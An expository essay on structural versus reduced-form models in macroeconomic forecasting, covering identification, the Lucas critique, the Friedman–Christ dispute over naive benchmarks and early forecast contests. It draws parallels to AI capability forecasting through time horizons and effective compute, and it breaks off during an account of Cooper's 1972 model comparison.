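# Structural and reduced-form models in macroeconomic forecasting, and what their record implies for forecasting AI

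## Structural models, reduced forms and naive benchmarks

Macroeconomic forecasting is the prediction of quantities that describe a whole economy, such as national income, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Some forecasters write equations for how they think the economy works, including what households spend and what firms produce, and use them to predict next year's figures. Others look for patterns in past figures and extend them. Economists have argued over which approach to use since the 1940s, and they now have a long record of past forecasts to use as evidence.

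Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), like macroeconomic forecasters, choose between modelling causes and extending past patterns. Some project how much computing power developers will have and use that to estimate what future systems will be able to do. Others fit a trend to past scores on a measure of ability and extend it. Macroeconomic forecasting has a much longer record, but it takes some care to interpret because economists do not use the key terms consistently.

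### What makes an equation structural

A structural equation describes one distinct part of how the economy works. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) sorted such equations into four kinds. Behavioural equations describe how people respond to their circumstances, such as households spending more when their income rises. Institutional equations describe rules such as tax schedules and bank reserve requirements. Technological equations relate the inputs of production to its output, and identities hold by definition. Koopmans belonged to the Cowles Commission, the American research group that turned systems of such equations into a working method in the 1940s. His colleague Christ (1951) added in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* that a structural equation holds exactly except for a random disturbance, which represents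 whatever the equation leaves out.

In *Structural Models and Econometrics*, a paper presented in 1954 and published after his death, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo (2015) called a relation structural when it holds under specified conditions that somebody could conceivably reproduce in an experiment. His example is a demand curve, which an economist could trace by fixing the price of a good, holding the buyer's income and all other prices constant, recording the quantity bought, and repeating this at another price. Any economic relation qualifies, however simple, so long as the economist can state the conditions under which it holds.

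Every such model takes some variables as given, which are called exogenous, and explains others, which are called endogenous. In his lecture slides *Structural vs. Reduced Form* (2021), the economist Phil Haile warns that theorists and statisticians use "exogenous" differently. Theorists apply it to anything they take as given, while statisticians use a stricter definition, requiring that the variable be independent of the unobserved disturbances. Koopmans's example of rainfall meets both definitions, since rain affects the market for a crop and the market does not affect the rain. The quality of a monopolist's product may meet only the theorist's definition, because the firm probably chose it in light of costs and demand that the researcher cannot see.

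### A two-equation economy

Two equations are enough to show the rest. Let Y be national income, C consumption and I investment. Households follow the behavioural equation

C = 20 + 0.6Y,

so that they spend 60 per cent of any extra income. The identity

Y = C + I

completes the model, and investment is exogenous.

Neither equation yields a forecast alone, because income depends on consumption and consumption depends on income. Substituting the household equation into the identity gives Y = 20 + 0.6Y + I. Collecting the income terms gives 0.4Y = 20 + I, and hence

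Y = 2.5(20 + I).

If investment is 100, income is 300 and consumption is 200. The number 2.5 appears in neither of the original equations. It reflects the repeated process by which one household's spending becomes another's income, so that 10 more of investment raises income by 25.

The solved equation is a reduced form, which expresses each outcome only in terms of things settled beforehand. *Haavelmo's Contributions to Simultaneous-Equations Estimation* (Chipman, 2014) traces its derivation to one of Haavelmo's papers of the mid-1940s. Christ explained that a forecaster who knows the reduced form can predict without "bothering with the structural equations at all", provided that the structure has not changed since the forecaster estimated the parameters. If it has changed, the old reduced form is wrong, and correcting it requires the structural parameters and knowledge of how the change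 affected them. The Lucas critique, the argument that fitted relations shift when policy changes because people change their expectations and behaviour, grew out of the same worry.

That is the strict, Cowles sense of the term, but "structural" and "reduced form" have both since changed meaning. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, recalls that "structural" originally meant invariant to some class of policy interventions. Economists now use it for any explicitly formulated model with parameters to estimate. "Reduced form" now also covers simple approximations to economic theory and studies that estimate a programme's effect without a formal model. Haile judges most present-day uses "either wrong or logically incoherent". Forecasters often use the term most loosely, for any model fitted to patterns in data without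 a theory of what generates them. The difference matters in practice because a forecaster can amend the equations behind a strict reduced form when the world changes, whereas a fitted pattern has no such equations behind it.

### Why data alone do not reveal the structure

Going backwards, from the reduced form to the structure, is often impossible. Suppose an economist has watched the small economy above for so long that she knows its reduced form exactly: Y = 50 + 2.5I and C = 50 + 1.5I. If she is sure that households look only at their own income, she can solve back to the 20 and the 0.6. But perhaps households also notice when firms build factories, and spend more in those years whatever their income. Then this equation is a candidate too:

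C = 25 + 0.5Y + 0.25I.

Substituting it into the identity gives 0.5Y = 25 + 1.25I, or Y = 50 + 2.5I, as before. Any spending share b between 0 and 1 gives the same equation for Y if the constant is 50(1 − b) and the direct effect of investment is 1.5 − 2.5b. More years of data on C, Y and I would not help her choose among these values of b.

Economists call this the identification problem. Koopmans explained it with a prankster who knows a market's true demand and supply equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the mixture as demand. Every observed pair of price and quantity fits the mixture as well as it fits the true demand equation, so no statistical test can tell them apart. If rain affects supply and has no place in demand, however, any mixture containing some of the supply equation will also contain rain, which distinguishes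 it from the demand equation. The demand equation is then identified, but the supply equation remains unidentified until some variable enters demand alone. The knowledge that rain has no place in demand has to come from theory or other evidence.

The ambiguity does no harm in plain forecasting. With investment at 100, both household equations give an income of 300. Their predictions differ when something alters household behaviour itself, which is why Christ cared about identification mainly for judging economic policy.

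### Vector autoregressions, DSGE models and naive benchmarks

If forecasting does not require the structure, a forecaster might leave it out. In 1980 Christopher Sims proposed a way to do this, the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. According to *Vector Autoregressions* (Stock and Watson, 2001), none of the existing approaches had come to seem especially trustworthy over the preceding decade. The paper's example uses US inflation, the unemployment rate and the interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers. Each variable has its own equation, with the previous four quarters of all three on the right, which makes twelve lagged terms and a constant. The forecaster estimates the coefficients by ordinary regression. To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds the predictions for next quarter back in and repeats.

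A VAR of this kind has the shape of a reduced form, though nobody derived it from a structural model. Using it to estimate causal effects brings back the identification problem. Stock and Watson used the same data to estimate, under two different assumptions, how an unexpected rise of one percentage point in the Federal Reserve's interest rate would affect unemployment. Unemployment rose by about 0.2 points, mostly in the third year, when they assumed that the Federal Reserve reacts to past inflation and unemployment, and by 0.5 points within a year when they assumed that it reacts to forecasts of both.

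Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are at the theoretical end of the range. A later review by Stock and Watson describes them as dynamic structural models with optimizing agents. The households and firms in such a model plan ahead ("dynamic"), random shocks upset their plans ("stochastic"), and all markets adjust together ("general equilibrium"). The two-equation economy assumed the 0.6, whereas a DSGE model would derive the household's spending from its income prospects, its patience and the interest rate. The solved model also has a reduced form, which looks much like a VAR whose coefficients are restricted by the theory.

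At the other extreme is the naive benchmark, a forecast that uses almost no information. If income was 280 two years ago and 290 last year, a "no change" forecast for this year is 290 and a "same change as last year" forecast is 300. These forecasts set a minimum standard. An elaborate model that cannot beat them does not improve the forecast for next year, though it may be useful for other purposes.

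### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Misses of 1, 1 and 4 points give an RMSE of about 2.4, while three misses of 2 points give exactly 2, although the average miss is 2 points in both cases. An RMSE means little by itself, because some variables are harder to predict than others and some periods are calmer than others. Economists therefore divide it by the RMSE of a benchmark over the same period. A ratio below 1 means the model beat the benchmark.

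Stock and Watson ran their VAR through such a test for 1985 to 2000. They estimated it on data up to a given quarter, made the forecasts, added one more quarter, estimated again, and so on. Dividing their VAR errors by those of the no-change forecast gives these ratios:

| Variable | 2 quarters ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
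| Interest rate | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Results can change a good deal with the forecast horizon, the time between the date of a forecast and the date it refers to. The VAR's advantage over a "no change" forecast had vanished at two years for inflation but was largest at that horizon for unemployment. Results also depend on the benchmark. An equation that predicted unemployment from only its own past was slightly better than the VAR at two and four quarters (an RMSE of 0.28 against 0.29, and 0.52 against 0.53) and clearly worse at eight (0.95 against 0.78).

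Models with exogenous variables raise a further difficulty because someone has to supply values for those variables. Suppose a forecaster using the two-equation model expects investment of 90 and so predicts an income of 275. Investment turns out to be 100 and income 304. Her unconditional forecast, which relied on her own guess about investment, missed by 29. Given the actual investment figure, the model yields 300, and this conditional forecast misses by only 4. The other 25 came from the guess about investment. The United States model that Christ took over from the economist Lawrence Klein had fourteen exogenous variables, including government spending, excise taxes and the excess reserves of banks, so an unconditional forecast required many guesses. A conditional forecast is the right test of the equations, but comparing it with a VAR or a no-change forecast is unfair, because those need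 no outside inputs and use no information from the future.

Data revisions can also let information from the future into a test. Statistical offices revise their first estimates of unemployment and inflation, sometimes years later, so a researcher who reruns an old contest with today's figures gives the models data that no forecaster had at the time. Stock and Watson acknowledge that their own test did this, which is one reason economists call such tests "pseudo" out-of-sample. Hindsight also affects the choice of model. Christ warned that economists who pick their equations after looking at the data will be too confident in their estimates, and he was willing to count past years as "future" only if the model's builder had not consulted them.

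### The corresponding terms in AI forecasting

AI has no national accounts, so forecasters must first choose a measure to forecast. A common choice is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's set has 228 software tasks, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work unattended. Direct extrapolation continues the past trend of such a measure without modelling its inputs, much like the economic forecast of "the same change as last year". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and extends it. *A Rosetta Stone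 for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does much the same with a general capability score, where a trend of 0.55 units a year becomes 1.65 units in three years, and cautions that the method ignores whatever drives the trend.

A compute-chain model starts by projecting training compute, the total computation used to develop an AI model, and then converts it into capability. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, so twice the compute with algorithms three times as efficient counts as six times as much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025)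 makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, so its forecast changes with the assumed growth of compute.

It is an open question whether a compute-chain model is structural. Its links have separate meanings, and one comes close to passing Haavelmo's test. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within families that share the same algorithms, which varies one input while holding the others roughly fixed. The algorithmic link is less secure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit depends on scale, so a slowdown in compute might also slow measured algorithmic progress. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that itself relies on effective compute, notes that this concept reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, and that progress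 may be faster at making existing abilities cheaper than at creating new ones. Compute may also be exogenous only in the theorist's sense of being set outside the model, since developers presumably buy more of it when their last model did well.

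## The theoretical case that policy analysis needs a structural model

An economist who is content to predict next year's income from this year's may still want a structural model before predicting what a new tax will do to it. The argument for this position took shape at the Cowles Commission in the 1940s and early 1950s, and it has four premises:

1. A new policy changes at least one of the relations that generate the data.
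2. The coefficients of a reduced form depend on several of those relations at once, so they move when any one of the relations changes.
3. To work out the new reduced form, a forecaster has to know the separate relations and how the policy alters them.
4. The relations that the policy does not alter directly stay as they were.

If all four are true, a pattern fitted under the old policy is a poor guide to the new one, however well it has forecast so far. In 1951, Milton Friedman doubted that an estimated model supplies the knowledge this argument requires. In 1976, Robert Lucas accepted that policy analysis needs structure, but argued that the relations in the models of his day would change when policy changed.

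### Autonomy

The Cowles economists called a relation "autonomous" if it survives changes elsewhere in the system. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, took the idea from his teacher Ragnar Frisch and explained it with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can accurately establish how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. A driver can use that relation to hold a chosen speed, but it may break down as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and heat that govern the engine are far more autonomous, because they hold whatever state the car is in. According to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, economists widely regard the 1944 work as the foundation of modern econometrics, though they disagree about what it meant.

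Christ described autonomy as the degree to which an equation is invariant under "possible or probable changes in structure", and noted that nobody had given it a numerical definition. Structural equations are the most autonomous, since each depends only on its own parameters, and reduced-form equations are the least. In the two-equation economy, the 0.6 in the household equation depends only on households, while the multiplier of 2.5 also depends on everything that determines how much of national income reaches them.

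A policy can make a fitted relation fail even if people's behaviour doesn't change, as a case in Haavelmo's later paper on structural models shows. A government plans to fix the price of a good, but the economist has only records of a free market, where outside news such as a threat of war affects both sellers and buyers. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers cut their purchases by 1 for every rise of 1 in the price, that news which raises the price by 1 also adds 1 to what they would buy at any given price, and that news accounts for half of the unexpected variation in price. Among periods that started from the same price, purchases then fall by an average of only 0.5 for each rise of 1. A government relying on that average would expect half the true effect, because the price rise it imposes would not come with news that increases demand.

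The buyers' response of −1 still holds under the new regime, but the average relation does not. A discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records Haavelmo making this point in general terms, along with an objection that the coefficient seemed to mean nothing other than the average of one variable given another. But the two differ in the price example, because the coefficient gives average purchases when somebody sets the price from outside, while the market records give average purchases when price and purchases both respond to the news. Haavelmo added that an economist can still estimate the −1 from market records if the method allows for how the free market works.

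### A new tax in the two-equation economy

Jacob Marschak, a former director of the Cowles Commission, argued in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), as Christ had, that economists need only the reduced form while the structure stays fixed, but that the reduced form fails when the structure changes. In the two-equation economy, the reduced form correctly gives an income of 300 when investment is 100, as long as households spend 20 plus 0.6 of their income.

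If the government introduces an income tax of 25 per cent and leaves the revenue unspent, households keep only 0.75Y. Their equation becomes C = 20 + 0.6 × 0.75Y, or C = 20 + 0.45Y. Substituting this into Y = C + I gives 0.55Y = 120, so income falls to about 218. The old reduced form has no tax term and still gives 300. The economist can correct it only because the tax law shows exactly how to rewrite the household equation. Christ hoped this would usually be so, since information about how a new policy changes the structure "is likely to be available".

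The correction also requires choosing the right household equation. The equation C = 25 + 0.5Y + 0.25I fits data from the untaxed economy exactly as well as the original, but with the tax it gives an income of 240.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on that choice. If the government spends 55 per cent of the revenue, income falls to 291 when households spend 0.6 of an extra unit of income, and rises to 308 when they spend 0.5. The tax raises income whenever the government spends a larger share of the revenue than households would have spent. Christ made the general point, citing the economist Paul Samuelson, that finding the direction of a policy's effect usually requires knowing the size of other parameters.

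This argument assumes that the tax is new. If the government had changed the rate many times for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, the rate would be exogenous, and economists could estimate its effect from past data without a theory of households. They therefore most need a structural model when a policy has no precedent.

### Lucas on expectations

Rewriting the household equation to account for the tax did not change the 0.6. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that numbers of this kind also change when policy changes. He was criticizing the use of large econometric models to show that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. He credited Marschak, among others, with anticipating most of his criticisms.

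In the standard approach, as Lucas set it out, the state of the economy follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y contains the variables that the model explains, x the exogenous variables (including policy instruments such as tax rates), ε random shocks, and θ the parameters, which economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they insert a new path for x and keep θ fixed. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise the decisions of people who look ahead. A firm deciding how much to invest bases its expectations of future prices and taxes on how they have behaved in the past. An economist who keeps θ fixed while policy changes is assuming that people still expect the old policy.

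Lucas replaced the arbitrary path with a policy rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

The parameters λ describe the rule, for example how far the government cuts taxes in a recession, and η stands for random departures from the rule. A change in λ alters both the path of taxes and θ, because people who understand the new rule revise their plans. The economist then has to estimate how θ depends on λ.

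Lucas's argument goes further than the Cowles argument. Christ and Marschak knew that the coefficients of a reduced form shift with policy, and they relied on the structural equations to correct for this. They classified a household spending equation such as "20 plus 0.6 of income" as behavioural and therefore structural. Lucas argued that such an equation already combines what households want with what they expect to earn, and that only what they want is independent of policy.

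The income figure of 218 is right if households regard the tax as permanent. If they are sure that it will end within a year, they may pay it out of savings and spend as before, in which case consumption stays at 200 and income at 300. An economist who compared consumption with after-tax income of 225 would then find that the 0.6 had become 0.8, since 20 + 0.8 × 225 = 200. Lucas cited this effect, a rise in the share of disposable income that households spend after an openly temporary tax surcharge, as a case in which the parameters change immediately.

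### Consumption, investment and the Phillips curve

He worked through three equations that every large model contained. For consumption he used Friedman's theory that households spend a constant share of their permanent income, the steady yearly amount worth as much as all the income they expect. John Muth had found the conditions under which the best forecast of future income is a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink by a constant proportion for each year further back. Under those conditions, an equation relating consumption to current and past income will forecast well.

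Suppose the government now announces a permanent supplement of 100 a year. Households who spend 0.9 of their permanent income immediately spend 90 more. The fitted relation predicts a gradual rise instead, because it was estimated on incomes whose changes were often temporary. If each year's weight is 0.6 of the next year's, and households value income a year ahead at 0.95 of income today, the relation predicts 39 of extra spending in the first year, 59 in the second and 72 in the third. This error fades with time, but Lucas found others that do not. When the supplement grows by a constant percentage each year, the ratio of predicted to actual extra spending settles at a value that can be above or below 1. When the supplement is random and averages zero, the relation predicts average consumption correctly but gets its variability wrong, because households learn to attach less weight to the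 latest year's income.

The investment case concerns a tax credit that lets firms deduct part of the price of new equipment from their tax bills. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments use the credit to fight recessions, hoping that firms will bring purchases forward before the credit ends.

Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and the cost of capital is 14 per cent, the rates Lucas took from Hall and Jorgenson. Ignoring the tax on profits, holding the machine for a year costs 29. A credit of 10 per cent lowers the purchase price to 90. If the credit is permanent, it also lowers the machine's resale value after a year from 85 to 76.5, and the year costs 26.1. If the credit lapses after a year, the resale value stays at 85 and the year costs only 17.6. The temporary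 credit therefore saves the firm about four times as much as the permanent one.

Lucas applied the same logic to an investment tax credit that comes and goes at random under a rule that firms understand. When the credit is frequent and always brief, introducing it raises the amount of capital that firms want by about seven times as much as under Hall and Jorgenson's assumption, partly because firms hold back purchases while they wait for it. When it is absent for five years on average and present for one, the increase is about 4.5 times as large. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas warned that slower adjustment would probably reduce them. He also doubted that anyone could evaluate the actual credit of 1962 in this way, because it was new and firms had no rule on which to base their expectations.

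The Phillips curve is the statistical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Lucas's version uses output in place of unemployment. In it, producers in many separate markets see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises more than they expected, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up, so they assume a bit of both and produce somewhat more. Total output therefore rises above normal only when prices are higher than people expected.

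Suppose people expect inflation of 2 per cent, its past average, and each point of unexpected inflation adds 0.5 per cent to output. Output is then 1 per cent above normal in a year of 4 per cent inflation. An economist who fits a line through such years will conclude that permanent inflation of 6 per cent would keep output 2 per cent above normal, but the gain disappears once people expect 6 per cent. More erratic policy also reduces the effect of surprise inflation on output, because producers attribute more of any surprise to the general price level. Economists had simulated most of the major models to test the claim that permanent changes in inflation leave average unemployment unaffected, and the results uniformly went against it. Lucas thought these tests beside the point because he could derive the same kind of apparent long-run trade-off from an economy that by construction had none.

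### Forecasting success and policy evaluation

Lucas acknowledged the "unquestioned success" of forecasters at short range but objected to what economists inferred from it. If θ were fixed, accurate short-run forecasts would imply reliable long-run policy evaluation, because both would rest on the same well-estimated parameters. Forecasters' own habits suggested that θ was not fixed. They seldom used data from before 1947, they often re-estimated their equations, and when an equation had erred in one direction for several periods, they shifted its constant by the average error.

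Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a method that resembled these habits, in which the parameters drift at random and the forecaster keeps updating them. Lucas used it to show that, under such drift, a model's forecast error for the next quarter can be small while uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is unlimited. He concluded that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation", and that comparisons of policy rules made with the existing models were invalid however well those models forecast. He judged the problem to be "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting.

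Lucas's remedy was a deeper structural model, and he acknowledged its limits. He thought economists could hope to predict responses to rules that people understand, but that no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. Structural econometricians went on to define their parameters in terms of preferences and technology, which policy presumably leaves alone. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, judged their record "at best, mixed". The data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and nobody had yet carried out the programme of estimating policy-invariant ones through actual shifts of policy. Lucas's argument shows that policy analysis needs invariant parameters, but not that economists have found them.

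### Friedman's objection and Christ's answer

Friedman had raised a more basic doubt 25 years earlier. Christ had found that his revision of Klein's model predicted 1948 no better than naive benchmarks, but he defended it by arguing that it might still predict the consequences of alternative policies, "while the naive model cannot". In a comment printed with Christ's paper, Friedman called this argument "at best misleading, at worst invalid".

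Friedman pointed out that a naive model can also make a policy prediction, because its user can simply assert that the policy will have no effect. For the 25 per cent tax, that prediction is an income of 300. If predictions of no change do as well as the econometric model from one year to the next, they might do as well for changes of policy. The econometric model's policy predictions also rest on coefficients estimated from year-to-year changes in the data, the same changes it had failed to predict. Anyone who uses the model for policy is claiming that those coefficients are closer to the truth than zeros would be, and Friedman held that the comparison with naive models contradicted this claim.

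Friedman granted that policy changes might differ in kind from ordinary ones, so that a model could predict them even if it failed on ordinary changes. But he called believing this without evidence "a pure act of faith" that nobody else had reason to share. He thought failure on one kind of change was a reason to have less faith in the model's predictions of a related kind. Bad guesses about the exogenous variables could not explain the failure, because Christ had used their actual 1948 values. Friedman approved of that procedure, since the model was meant to make only conditional predictions. He admitted that a single year proved little, and said he was assuming that further evidence would not reverse the result.

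Christ's printed reply addressed Klein's criticisms but not Friedman's. He came closest to answering Friedman in the paper itself, where he thought that the econometric model would probably have the advantage when exogenous variables change by large or irregular amounts, because naive models are then at their weakest. In 1948 the model had done better than the no-change forecast on variables that moved more than usual. He conceded that he had no rigorous way to tell in advance when this would happen, and that the pattern was unsurprising, since a no-change forecast always does poorly on whatever changes most. The evidence is weaker still because he could identify those variables only afterward.

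Friedman was right about the burden of proof, because calling an equation structural is no reason to trust its coefficients, and Christ offered only a possibility where he needed a demonstration. But losing to a naive benchmark is weaker evidence against a model's policy predictions than Friedman implied, because a model can miss for different reasons and a one-year forecast contest doesn't show which reason applies. Suppose that the two-equation model is exactly right and that a sudden scare cuts household spending by 40. Without the tax, income falls from 300 to 200, so the model and a no-change forecast both miss by 100. The model is still right about the tax, which lowers income by 27 per cent with or without the scare. If the model had missed because its 0.6 was wrong, its answer about the tax would have been wrong too.

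Friedman's view that forecasting failure is evidence against a model's policy predictions is compatible with Lucas's view that forecasting success is not evidence for them. Christ tested equations without adjustment, so their failure was evidence against the equations themselves. The successful forecasters Lucas described, however, owed part of their accuracy to corrections made outside the equations.

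### Marschak's Maxim

Friedman advised economists to stop building models of the whole economy for the time being and to study the subjects of individual structural equations one at a time. Marschak, on the opposite side of the dispute, had already reached the related conclusion that many policy questions require only some combination of a structural model's parameters, which is often easier to estimate than the full set. Heckman named this Marschak's Maxim in his 2010 comparison of structural and programme-evaluation methods.

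The tax again provides an example. Write s for the share of extra income that households spend, t for the tax rate and Y₀ for income without the tax. If the government leaves the revenue unspent, every household equation that fits the untaxed economy leads to the same formula for income with the tax:

Y = Y₀ / (1 + t × s/(1 − s)).

With s at 0.6 the divisor is 1.375 and income is 218, and with s at 0.5 the divisor is 1.25 and income is 240. The constant in the household equation and any direct effect of investment on spending drop out. An economist who learned s from a survey of households could take Y₀ from a VAR, or even from a no-change forecast, and still predict the effect of the tax. Predicting the effect of higher investment doesn't require s, because the reduced-form coefficient of 2.5 is enough.

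The Maxim therefore weakens the third premise of the Cowles argument, since a forecaster needs only the parts of the structure that bear on the policy in question. Lucas's point still applies to those parts, because the s in the formula has to be the share that households will spend once they have judged how long the tax will last.

Theory cannot settle how far such a share moves. In the example of the permanent supplement, the fitted relation predicted only 39 of the 90 that households spent in the first year. That prediction assumes that each past year's income has 0.6 times the weight of the following year's. If the figure is 0.1, because most changes in income have turned out to last, the same relation predicts 81. Lucas's argument holds equally in both economies, but a forecaster who kept the old coefficients would be off by only a tenth in the second. His ratios of 4.5 and seven for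 the tax credit also came from an assumed rule and an assumed speed of adjustment, not from measurements of how firms responded. Only the record of actual policy changes can show whether fitted relations usually shift by a tenth or by more than half.

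## Forecast tests of the large econometric models, 1951 to the 1980s

Economists have far more ordinary forecasts to examine than changes of policy, and the record begins with the 1951 paper over which Friedman and Christ disagreed. Christ started from a model that Klein had fitted to American data for the years up to 1941. The economist Andrew Marshall had already compared its equations with actual results for 1946 and 1947. The consumption equation's predictions were about 15 per cent too low in both years. The output equation's prediction for 1946 was too high by 61 billion dollars at 1934 prices, more than half of that year's net national product.

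### Christ's test on 1948

Christ revised the model by dropping three equations whose results no other equation used. He added the real money stock to the consumption equation because it had roughly doubled since the 1930s. He also replaced the output equation with one relating output to employment, and added an equation for wages. He then estimated the ten resulting equations, in most cases on the years 1922 to 1941 plus 1946 and 1947. He left out 1942 to 1945 because wartime government controls had displaced some ordinary economic relations. This gave him 22 years of data for estimation and one year, 1948, for the test.

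Christ first tested each equation separately, checking whether its error for 1948 was larger than its past errors would lead one to expect. All of them passed except the consumption equation. Friedman suspected that the test allowed errors that were too large, and the result for the output equation supports him. Its error was 7.8 billion dollars, and it passed because the test allowed at least 11.2 billion, although output had typically changed by only 5 billion from one year to the next.

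The harder test compared the model's forecasts with two naive rules, "no change" and "the same change as last year". Christ made the forecasts from the reduced form, giving it the actual 1948 values of the exogenous variables. These are some of the results, in billions of 1934 dollars except where the table gives another unit:

| Variable | Outcome in 1948 | Model | No change | Same change as last year |
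|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private output | 90.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Disposable income | 79.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| Consumption | 82.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 76.9 |
| Private wage bill (current dollars) | 114.7 | 107.6 | 104.7 | 117.9 |
| Price level (1934 = 1) | 2.03 | 2.17 | 1.88 | 2.19 |
| Corporate bond yield (per cent) | 3.08 | 2.73 | 2.86 | 2.98 |

Each naive rule had a smaller error than the model on 7 of the 13 variables. The model also got the direction of change wrong for 6 of them. It predicted that output, employment, income and consumption would fall, but all four rose.

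Christ had estimated this reduced form by ordinary regression, without using what the structural equations imply about its coefficients. His second set of forecasts used some of these restrictions. They should have made the estimates more precise if the theory behind them was right, but the forecasts got worse. The no-change rule was more accurate in 15 of 21 comparisons, and the same-change rule in 13. The 21 forecasts cover the same 13 variables, because a variable that appears in several structural equations received a forecast from each. Disposable income came out at 65.0, 70.9 or 78.4, depending on which equation supplied the restrictions.

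Christ found a similar result when he compared methods of estimating the structural equations. Ordinary regression gives biased estimates when several variables determine one another, so the Cowles economists had developed special techniques for such systems. For 1948, ordinary regression had clearly smaller errors than these techniques in four equations, clearly larger errors in two, and about the same in five. This did not surprise Christ, since ordinary regression predicts well as long as the structure stays the same.

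### The zero point and Klein's reply

Friedman used his comment to explain why such crude rules belonged in the test. An error of a billion dollars is neither large nor small in itself, and expressing it as a percentage doesn't settle the matter, because if households spend ten times as much as they save, the same error is 2 per cent of consumption and 20 per cent of saving. Friedman used the no-change rule as the "zero point" of the scale because it amounts to a theory in which nothing makes the economy change. A model that cannot beat it accounts for none of the forces behind year-to-year changes. He thought the same-change rule was a fair test only for models that had already beaten the no-change rule, since it shows whether a model explains anything beyond a steady trend.

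Klein refused any responsibility for the exercise and objected most strongly to the data. Christ's figures showed real output falling by more than 10 per cent between 1946 and 1947, while employment rose by 2.5 million and the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production rose from 170 to 187. Klein blamed the price indexes Christ had used to remove inflation, because Klein thought they understated prices in 1946. These two years were the only postwar observations in the sample, and the 1948 forecasts also started from the 1947 figures.

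Klein also accused Christ of misusing the model. Christ had estimated a set of structural equations but forecast from separate regressions that ignored most of them. The structural equation for the bond yield gave 2.99 per cent for 1948, closer to the actual 3.08 than either naive rule. Klein then built a smaller system of six equations, supplied it with the actual price level, and beat both naive rules on four of six variables. He also objected that Christ had forecast mechanically, whereas a competent forecaster would have looked at recent surveys of consumers and investors and corrected equations that had lately been erring in one direction.

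Christ accepted most of the criticism of the data but not all of the other criticisms. Klein's smaller system did poorly on the two variables that mattered most. It put income at $68 billion and consumption at $73 billion, when the actual figures were $79.9 billion and $82.8 billion. Christ had tried solving the full set of structural equations for income and the price level but got only absurd answers. Christ and Klein also had different aims, since Klein wanted the best possible forecast and Christ wanted to evaluate a procedure that other economists could repeat with the same result.

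Klein was right that a test on faulty data cannot condemn econometric models in general, and he added that a single year would tell economists practically nothing anyway. The score also depended partly on an arbitrary choice of variables. Klein had objected that a model with ten estimated equations can make only ten separate predictions, and Christ calculated that the model would beat the no-change rule on three to six of the ten, depending on which three variables he left out. But bad data do not excuse this particular model. Geoffrey Moore of the National Bureau of Economic Research, another commentator, noticed that changing only the 1946 figures substantially changed the 1948 forecasts, and concluded that the model must rest on a weak foundation.

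### Longer contests

Klein later built an annual model of the United States with Arthur Goldberger, and economists tested it in similar ways. *The Klein-Goldberger Forecasts for 1951, 1952 and 1954, Compared with Naive-Model Forecasts* (Koopmans 1956) extended the comparison to three forecast years. According to *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper 1972), Christ tested the first two versions of the model and again found that the naive rules forecast better. Daniel Suits found that a later version beat the rules Christ had used. Jon Cunnyngham then found that autoregressions, equations that predict a variable from its own past values, beat the model. The results therefore depended on the strength of the benchmark as well as on the model.

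Cooper ran the largest of these comparisons. He thought earlier ones were unfair because each model had its own data and forecast period, and because some models took as given variables that others had to explain. A model that treats net exports as exogenous, for instance, has an advantage in predicting national income over one that has to forecast them. He fitted seven quarterly models of the American economy to the same data for 1949 to 1960 and used them to predict each quarter from 1961 to 1965. He supplied the actual values of their exogenous variables and marked the cases where a model also received price indexes that other models had to predict. He used an autoregression for each variable as the benchmark.

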